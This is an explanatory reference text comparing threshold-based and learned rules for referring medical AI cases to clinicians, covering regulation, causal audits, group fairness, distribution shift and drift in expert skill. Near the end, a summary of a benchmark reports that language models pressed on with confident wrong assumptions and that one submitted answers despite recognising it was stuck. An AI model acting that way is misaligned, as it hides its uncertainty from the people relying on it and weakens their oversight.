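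Many learned policies are just as easy to adjust as an uncertainty threshold. According to *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024), most calculate a referral score, which is higher when the expert is more likely than the model to be right, and refer the cases above a cut-off. A designer who wants the model to keep 80% of cases can set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of past scores, without retraining. CoDoC's fitted rule is even simpler, because it consists of bands of model scores that a hospital can print in a protocol. A policy becomes hard to inspect when it uses the whole image or patient record to decide, whether or not the designer fitted it to clinicians' decisions.

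### Locked models and later changes

Joint training changes the diagnostic model, so a hospital can't use it on a "locked" model, which users can run but not modify. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that this restriction rules out most earlier methods of learning to defer in medicine. CoDoC avoids the problem because it is a separate referral layer, although its designers accept that training the two parts together might improve accuracy.

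A separate layer leaves the model unchanged but may change the product's intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a model as an aid to radiologists, and a hospital adds a rule that lets it clear exams alone. *Recital 128* of the EU's AI Act treats a high-risk system as new if its intended purpose changes, or if another change, such as a new software architecture, may affect its compliance with the Act. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after any such "substantial modification". Medical devices in Europe also fall under separate device law.

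Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This exception could suit a policy that refits itself on new readings. It less clearly covers a cut-off that a manager moves by hand, since the recital describes systems that adapt automatically. If it doesn't, the answer would depend on whether the new cut-off could affect compliance, and a change that lets the model clear many more exams plausibly could. Combining systems raises further questions, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) includes a case about modifying a medical AI system used together with others.

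The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles planned changes to AI-enabled devices through "predetermined change control plans", which it describes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA's guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* notes that these plans can cover significant modifications.

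A threshold should be easy to describe in such a plan. The manufacturer could state that the lower cut-off may move between 0.05 and 0.12, as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of exams stays above a given level. The manufacturer could also describe how it would refit and test a learned policy, but the regulator would have to approve the procedure without knowing which patients the new policy would refer. The guidance is for manufacturers, so a hospital that builds its own referral layer probably can't rely on the manufacturer's plan.

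Both sets of rules give reason to keep the referral rule separate from the diagnostic model. They give less reason to choose a plain threshold over a learned policy, because either one can turn an aid into a system that decides cases alone.

### Learned policies that people can read

A designer can also make the learned policy readable. *Preferential Mixture-of-Experts* (Pradier, Zazo and colleagues, 2021) uses a gate, a small model that chooses for each patient between a human rule and a trained classifier. The gate is a weighted sum of patient features, and training penalises large weights so that most of them shrink towards zero. A doctor can read the remaining weights as a list of reasons for following the human rule.

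Training has two stages. The first fits the gate and classifier for accuracy alone and records their loss, *L**. The second makes the gate follow the human rule as often as possible while keeping the loss at or below (1 + ε)*L**. The researchers set ε at 0.1, allowing a loss up to 10% higher.

The method was tested on 36,780 people with HIV, to predict whether a treatment would suppress the virus for at least 40 days. The area under the ROC curve was 0.74, compared with 0.69 for a gate trained for accuracy alone, and the average weight on the human rule rose from 53% to about 62%. The gate gave more weight to the human rule for some patients, including those who had already had more courses of treatment. In a second test on 3,865 people with depression, accuracy hardly changed, while the weight on the human rule rose from 31% to between 45% and 48%.

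Even when a gate is readable, the reasons read from it can be unreliable. Over ten training runs on the HIV data, the average weight for the amount of virus in the blood was −0.024, with a spread of 0.027, so even its sign is uncertain. In the depression test, the feature "office or outpatient visit" counted against the human rule in the gate trained for accuracy and in favour of it in the other gate. Pradier and colleagues warn that training from different starting points can produce different gates, and they advise averaging several runs. As with cut-offs, several policies may fit the data equally well, and someone who reads one of them won't see the others.

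In both tests, a coded guideline stood in for the human. For depression, it favoured an antipsychotic for patients with anxiety or insomnia and advised against one for overweight patients. If no such guideline exists, the researchers suggest training a classifier to imitate past human decisions, but that classifier can't use information that only the clinician has. More recent readable gates, such as the one in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), choose between different kinds of model instead of between a model and a person.

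### Measuring the effect of referral

An auditor can also judge a rule by its results, even if nobody can read it. Palomba and colleagues treat referral like a medical treatment and ask how much it changes the accuracy of decisions on the referred cases.

This is simple if the hospital also records what the model would have answered on referred cases. The average effect is

(expert's accuracy on referred cases) − (model's accuracy on the same cases).

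In the first example in this reference, a radiologist decided 400 of 1,000 exams and got 360 right. If the model would have got 320 of them right, referral raised accuracy on those exams by 10 percentage points. The system's overall accuracy is only 4 points higher than the model's alone, because the system referred 40% of exams. When few cases go to the expert, a large benefit to those patients can barely change overall accuracy.

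Sometimes the model's answers on referred cases are unavailable, for instance because its owner won't release them. A hospital that adds a model to human decision-making instead lacks clinicians' answers on the cases the model decides, since no clinician reads them. Either way, an auditor can compare cases just above the referral cut-off, which experts decide, with cases just below it, which the model decides. This method is called regression discontinuity. If experts are right on 88% of the cases just above and the model on 84% of those just below, referral raises accuracy by about 4 percentage points at the cut-off, which suggests that the system should refer slightly more cases. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of referral on cases far from the cut-off.

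The comparison also depends on cases just above and just below the cut-off being alike. The expected accuracy of both the model and the expert must change smoothly around the cut-off, and data can contradict this assumption but cannot confirm it. Screening records make the comparison harder because they count a cancer that the model wrongly clears as a correct answer until symptoms or a later exam reveal it.

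Both calculations assume that the decision on one case doesn't depend on where the system sends the others. This assumption fails if experts tire, or if they read differently when disease is more common among their cases.

Palomba and colleagues tested the method on seven systems, from a plain confidence threshold to jointly trained policies, and give detailed results for the most accurate system on each of five datasets. On CIFAR-10H, referral raised accuracy on the referred images by about 2 points when every image went to the human and by 26.5 points when only 10% did, so the system was choosing its referrals well. On Galaxy Zoo, referral lowered accuracy on the referred images when the model kept less than 70% of all images. When it kept 80% and 90%, the estimated gains of 6.8 and 9.6 points were too uncertain to show a benefit. Comparisons at the referral cut-off were also mostly inconclusive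 on real data, partly because the test sets were small.

On chest X-rays, the effect reached 26.2 points for men but was smaller and not statistically significant for women. The researchers go too far in concluding that referral benefited men but not women. They corrected for hundreds of tests, which set a very strict standard for significance, and showing that the sexes differ requires a direct test of the difference.

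An audit like this works for any rule with a recorded referral score, so it favours neither thresholds nor learned policies. It also partly removes one advantage of thresholds, which is that a hospital can run one without knowing how often its radiologists err. To show that referral helps, the hospital still has to measure their accuracy, at least as a group.

### Differences between patient groups

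A single threshold applies the same cutoff to every case, but its effects can differ greatly between groups of patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five datasets where models tend to rely on misleading clues. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed.

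Average accuracy on the cases the model kept rose with the threshold on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst-performing group rose less or fell. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, raising the threshold until the model kept half the cases increased accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

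Their explanation uses the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. At a threshold τ, the model keeps the cases with margins above τ, which it gets right, and those with margins below −τ, which it gets wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy on the group's kept cases when the model is right on more than half of the group, and reduces it when the model is right on less than half.

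The table shows this for three invented groups whose margins have a standard deviation of 1, with a threshold of 1 on the same scale. The last column also assumes an expert who is right on 90% of referred cases in every group.

| Average margin | Model alone | Cases the model keeps | Share referred | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 48% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 67% | 83% |
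| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 67% | 71% |

The gap between the top two groups widens from 24 to 27 points on the cases the model keeps. For the whole system, it shrinks to 10 points because experts decide more of the weaker group's cases. Jones and colleagues measured only the cases the model kept, so their results don't show that referral to a good expert would widen the overall gap.

But overall gaps can also widen. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often inoffensive tweets were wrongly flagged if they were in African-American English. This gap in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate in both dialects. When a comparison rule divided the tweets between the classifier and the expert, the gap rose to 0.449. If the expert's accuracy doesn't vary, a good comparison rule acts as a plain threshold,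 so thresholds could widen the gap too.

Confident errors could produce this effect. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 50 of 100 inoffensive tweets in African-American English and 25 of 100 other inoffensive tweets. It is confident about 40 of the 50 errors in the first group and 5 of the 25 in the second, so it decides those cases itself and refers the rest to an expert. If she corrects nine in ten of the errors referred to her, 41 false flags remain in the first group and 7 in the second. Both groups have fewer false flags, but the gap between them has grown from 25 to 34 percentage points. An auditor should therefore look at each group's error rate as well as the gap.

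A different expert made more errors on tweets outside African-American English and had a gap of 0.084. This gap was larger than the previous expert's, but the combined system's gap was smaller, at 0.151. Joint training didn't produce a significantly smaller gap than the comparison rule. Testing the model and the expert separately isn't enough to predict the gap for the two together.

One remedy is to make the model perform more evenly across groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues did this by training their models to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy in the worst-performing groups as well. The method requires a group label for each training case, which records don't always include.

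PecMan, Zhang and colleagues' system for people-centred medical image analysis, builds fairness into the referral policy. It trains a separate classifier for each patient group, such as men and women. A gating network then determines from the image alone which classifiers to use and whether to consult a clinician, and another network merges the answers. The system needs patients' group labels only for training.

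The researchers compared methods by area under the ROC curve, with a penalty for differences in performance between groups, averaged over all levels of coverage. The reference column interpolates between the results of an ordinary model deciding every case and clinicians deciding every case, so it doesn't involve choosing which cases to refer.

| Dataset (groups compared) | Reference | Learned deferral | Deferral with fairness penalty | PecMan |
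|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, skin lesions (sex) | 90.5 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| CMMD, mammograms (age) | 84.2 | 82.5 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays (sex) | 91.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays (race) | 90.3 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 92.2 |

Ordinary learned deferral was no better than the reference on two of the four datasets, so fitting a policy to an expert's decisions doesn't by itself make the results fairer. PecMan did best throughout, but part of its lead comes from merging answers, which a pure referral system doesn't do. Even when a clinician saw every case, PecMan was more accurate than the clinician alone.

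The clinicians were simulated, with random errors. On three of the datasets, they were equally accurate on every patient. A plain threshold suits that situation, but the comparison didn't include one. A threshold on a model trained to perform evenly across groups would have been a useful test, since this one-line rule might have achieved some of the same fairness.

PecMan's gating network is as hard to read as the diagnostic models it chooses between, so an auditor has to judge it by its results in each group. Thresholds also have to be judged this way, which is slow for small groups. A group that makes up 10% of 100,000 women screened would have about 60 cancers at a rate of six per 1,000 exams. A system that finds 54 of them has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 80% to 95%.

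## Which rule holds up when patients, equipment or readers change?

Designers set a referral rule using past cases, but hospitals later buy new machines, hire new radiologists and invite new groups of women to screening. Researchers call the resulting difference between old and new cases a distribution shift. Google's mammography system needed its threshold recalibrated in the English health service because of such a shift, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

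Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) warn in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that AI software trained on one set of processed images may work less well on images from other machines or from machines with different settings. Manufacturers also regularly update the AI software, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes, and a new version may give the same mammogram a different score.

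### How each rule fails

A threshold fails when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a cancer that would have scored 0.40 on the old machine scores 0.05 on the new one. A rule that refers scores between 0.1 and 0.9 then clears the woman without a radiologist seeing her exam. The hospital can correct this by moving the cut-offs if the new machine lowers every score but keeps the exams in the same order, but no cut-off will fully correct it if the order changes.

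A learned policy can fail in the same way. CoDoC would also clear this woman, because it uses only the score. A policy that takes the image as input could in principle refer unfamiliar images, but ordinary training gives it no examples of them, so its output on such images may be as unreliable as the model's. Referral policies can also be manipulated through their inputs. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) cites research on defences.

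Changes in the expert affect uncertainty thresholds and learned deferral policies differently. In an invented example, cases of kinds A and B are equally common, and a model is right on 70% of each and equally uncertain about both. A threshold refers both kinds, while a learned policy fitted to the original expert refers only A.

| Expert | No referral | Threshold | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
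| Original: 90% right on A, 60% on B | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Replacement: 60% right on A, 90% on B | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| Original, 15 points worse on everything: 75% on A, 45% on B | 70% | 60% | 72.5% |

When the expert's pattern of errors reverses, the learned policy does worse than no referral at all, while the threshold is unaffected. When the expert becomes less accurate on all cases, the threshold's performance falls more than the learned policy's, because the threshold still sends her the cases she handles badly.

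The kinds of cases an expert gets wrong can also change while the staff stays the same. Suppose a policy has learned to assign exams of dense breasts to the model because a radiologist often misread them. If the hospital then gives her three-dimensional images that let her read those exams accurately, the policy will still assign them to the model until someone refits it.

Both rules can become wrong if the disease becomes more or less common, even if the model and the radiologist work as before. Suppose a model's scores are calibrated where 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, and the model moves to a clinic where 12 in 1,000 do. If cancers and healthy breasts look the same as before, the odds of cancer at every score roughly double. A score of 0.10 now means a risk of about 18%, so a clinic that wants to refer every woman with a risk above 10% must lower its cut-off to about 0.05.

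CoDoC describes the scores of diseased and healthy patients separately, so its bands stay the same for a given λ, the weight on sensitivity. But the right λ depends on how common the disease is. If a missed cancer costs *M*, a false alarm costs *A* and a share π of patients have the disease, then

λ/(1 − λ) = π*M* / ((1 − π)*A*).

When the disease becomes twice as common, the right-hand side roughly doubles, so a hospital that keeps the same λ gives missed cancers too little weight.

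### What monitoring can detect

A hospital can see changes in the scores and the referral rate immediately, without knowing who has cancer. If a rule normally refers 35% of 1,000 exams a week, chance typically moves that figure by about 1.5 percentage points, so a jump to 40% would stand out within a week. But if a new machine lowers only the scores of exams with cancer, the referral rate hardly changes, because only about 6 in 1,000 exams have cancer.

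Confident misses are much harder to detect. At the rates in the German simulation, a programme that screens 100,000 women, 600 of them with cancer, would have about 18 cancers among 63,000 cleared exams. If a new machine doubled that number to 36, a random check of 14,000 cleared exams would contain, on average, 8 cancers instead of 4. That difference is only just distinguishable from chance, and the radiologists doing the check would overlook some of the cancers. A programme in which a second radiologist still reads every exam gets this check without extra work.

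The expert's accuracy can be measured only on the cases she receives, and only once their outcomes are known. If it falls, she may have got worse or the cases may have got harder. Occasionally mixing old cases with known answers into her work can help distinguish the two, but it won't show how well she handles new kinds of case.

What a hospital needs for refitting depends on what has changed:

| Change | Threshold | Learned policy |
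|---|---|---|
| New software version | Old exams rescored by the new version, with their known outcomes | The same, plus the old expert decisions, which remain valid |
| New imaging machine | New exams with outcomes | New exams with outcomes and expert decisions |
| New expert | Her average accuracy | Her decisions on many kinds of case, or the assumption that she resembles her colleagues |

If the hospital only wants to keep the referral rate constant, it can reset the cut-off using recent scores, without needing outcome data. This restores the workload but not necessarily the accuracy.

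### CoDoC on a new population and new readers

Dvijotham and colleagues' second American test of CoDoC used exams from a community screening centre that were new to the diagnostic model. Women there were screened every year, and a single radiologist read each exam with access to three-dimensional images. The model was clearly less accurate on these exams than on the English ones.

The researchers refitted the referral rule on 4,392 local exams and used 4,391 others to choose between candidate rules, with 139 cancers among them. They then tested the result on a further 8,981 exams, which included 174 cancers. One version raised sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points over the radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2). Another raised specificity by 3.2 points (2.6 to 3.7). The number of reads fell by 55%, although the paper also says the rule needed 0.55 more reads per exam than the model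 alone, which would be a reduction of only 45%.

The gain in sensitivity amounts to about 12 more cancers detected, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 23. The gain in specificity is more certain, because the test set contained far more healthy women than women with cancer. Both results show that a hospital can adapt the rule with local data. But all the results at this centre come from locally fitted rules, so they don't show whether a rule carried over unchanged from England would have done nearly as well or much worse.

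Dvijotham and colleagues write that tuning on 40 cases from a new site was enough to improve on both the model and the clinician, so a hospital might not need thousands of exams. But 40 ordinary exams would contain less than one cancer on average, so the sample must have been unusually rich in cancers. The main text gives no accuracy figures for this result.

The second test comes closer to testing robustness, because the researchers didn't refit the rule. They applied CoDoC to English exams read by radiologists whose opinions had not been used to fit it, and compared each radiologist's results with and without CoDoC. On average, sensitivity rose by 5.4 points (2.5 to 8.2) and specificity by 0.9 points (0.6 to 1.1). Every radiologist improved on at least one of the two measures, but some may have got worse on the other.

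Only the readers changed in this test. They worked in the same screening programme, and the model scored women from the population it had been trained on. A change of reader was also unlikely to affect CoDoC much, because it learns how readers do on average at each score and ignores their individual habits. The result supports pooling radiologists' past readings, but it doesn't show that a detailed profile of one radiologist would work for another. Neither test included a plain uncertainty threshold. Elsewhere, a simple search for cut-offs had matched CoDoC when the tuning sets were large, so it might have adapted to the American centre just as well.

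### Thresholds and learned rules on damaged images

Wundram and Baumgartner compared the two kinds of rule by adding blur and random noise to their retinal photographs at five levels of severity. Most methods behaved much the same on blurred images as on clean ones, but noise did more damage. The learned method that selected cases from the outputs of several classifiers consistently referred images that the model would have got right and kept those it would have got wrong. The method with an extra "refer" class became harder to control, and lowering the penalty for referral sometimes made it refer fewer images.

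On noisy images, only two of the five uncertainty measures still worked as intended, and the model's ordinary output probability was not one of them. SWAG did best. It records how a network's weights move late in training, fits a bell curve to them, draws ten slightly different networks from that curve and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. The other was a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of values for each weight, but its uncertainty values were so small that a threshold would be hard to set. Monte Carlo dropout did worst, as it had on clean images.

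As in the test on clean images, neither learned method had data about an expert, so these results show only that a well-chosen uncertainty measure did better than these two ways of training a referral rule.

The researchers also tested the models on photographs from a camera that had not supplied any of the training images. None of the models diagnosed glaucoma acceptably on these, so the researchers didn't compare the referral rules. But a hospital needs its referral rule most when the model fails. The best rule would have sent almost every photograph to a specialist, and a comparison could have shown whether any of the uncertainty measures came close to doing so.

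### Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar places

Researchers have also studied shifts with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and can hand control to an expert partway through. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained a "novice" agent on one set of tasks and tested it on less familiar ones, such as larger mazes, harder video-game levels or blocks in new colours. During testing, a simulated expert could take over at any step, but with a penalty. The expert was unavailable during training, so a deferral policy couldn't learn from the expert's past decisions.

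The study compared 23 methods in 19 environments. With one simple rule, the novice asked for help at random with a fixed probability. With others, it asked when its confidence fell below a threshold, using measures such as its top probability or entropy. A more elaborate group used Deep SVDD, a trained network that flags situations unlike those in the training data. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies by trial and error, with access to the test tasks and the expert that a real designer wouldn't have.

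No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Confidence thresholds clearly beat Deep SVDD, a detector built to recognize unfamiliar situations, in 10 of them, mostly in the video games and robot tasks. But asking for help at random also beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In those environments, the novice's confidence probably revealed little about where it needed help, because a threshold on a reliable signal should beat random requests.

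The policies trained under test conditions did much better than the best of the other methods in 10 of the 19 environments, and the best simple method came reasonably close in the other 9. This comparison favors the simple methods, because the researchers picked the best one for each environment after seeing the test results. Among the trained policies, those given the novice's raw observations did better than those given only its internal signals in 15 of the 19 environments. As with CoDoC, a rule based only on the model's confidence can miss information about when to refer.

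To set thresholds without the expert, Danesh and colleagues simulated the problem on familiar tasks. They trained a deliberately weak copy of the novice and used the real novice as the expert. In all but two environments, thresholds chosen this way did almost as well as thresholds chosen under the true test conditions. However, the method requires knowing roughly how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, and the researchers excluded environments where they couldn't make the weak copy match that performance. A hospital could test a referral rule in a similar way with a deliberately weakened model, but only if it could estimate how much worse the real model would do on a new machine.

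*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 programming and database tasks from which people had removed or obscured essential information. The models could ask a simulated human for it. With complete information, they solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, the figure fell to between 5% and 39%, and no model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks.

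The models, which date from early 2026, failed in different ways. Two GPT models usually proceeded on confident but wrong assumptions, which a confidence threshold wouldn't catch. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A fixed rule requiring it to ask a question whenever it expressed doubt might have helped in those cases, but the study didn't test one.

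Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions by rewarding relevant ones and penalising irrelevant ones. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa, although the gains were smaller than on the training tasks. Learned help-seeking can therefore still work after some kinds of shift. But the transfer test used only 30 tasks of each kind, with the same simulated human and the same way of hiding information. The simulated human could also always supply the missing information, whereas a radiologist may be wrong.

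A model that does poorly at a task may also be worse at judging when to involve a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model shared a maze with a person and chose who should move. Three models that could solve the maze alone involved the person on about 80% of first moves when the person had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. A fourth, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, was not selective in this way. The human players were four of the paper's authors. The study also compared different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a shift weakens a single model.

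### Experts whose skill drifts

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies a learned deferral policy for an expert whose accuracy changes over time. It cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The best rule is the same as for an expert with constant accuracy, except that the expert's chance of being right on a case depends on the time.

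One version of their policy trains a separate referral output for each position in a session, such as the tenth or fiftieth case. It has no output for positions beyond the longest training session, so the designer must choose a workaround, such as reusing the last output. Another version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. For each case, the network receives the image or text and whether the expert was right on the last referred case with a known outcome, so it can respond to changes that don't follow a fixed schedule.

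Mou and colleagues tested both versions on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. Some simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of real crowd workers, and others followed a radiologist's changes over a working week. Both versions were consistently more accurate than a standard learned policy that ignored time. That comparison shows that tracking the expert over time improves a learned policy, but not whether a threshold adjusted to her recent average accuracy would have done as well. If her accuracy changes by the same amount on every case, such a threshold may achieve much of the gain with far less data.

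*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* simulates experts whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random guessing and who are not always available. Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON, their system for experts who tire, also worked with simulated experts whose fatigue patterns were not in its training data.

A policy that relies on recent results can also keep bypassing an expert after her performance recovers. During training, the recurrent network received feedback on whether the expert was right on every case, but in use it receives this only for cases it refers. If the policy stops referring to her after several mistakes in a row, it gets no new results, so her record can't show when she has recovered. Sending her a few cases at random would keep the record current, but would lead to some worse decisions while she is still doing badly.

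Feedback also has to arrive before the expert's accuracy changes again. A fraud team may learn within weeks whether an analyst was right, but a screening programme may not discover a missed cancer for years. A policy that relies on the radiologist's latest results would then be responding to how she read years earlier. Mou and colleagues also examine late, wrong and missing feedback, but their policy is meant to follow changes in accuracy within a morning, and screening feedback can take far longer than that to arrive.
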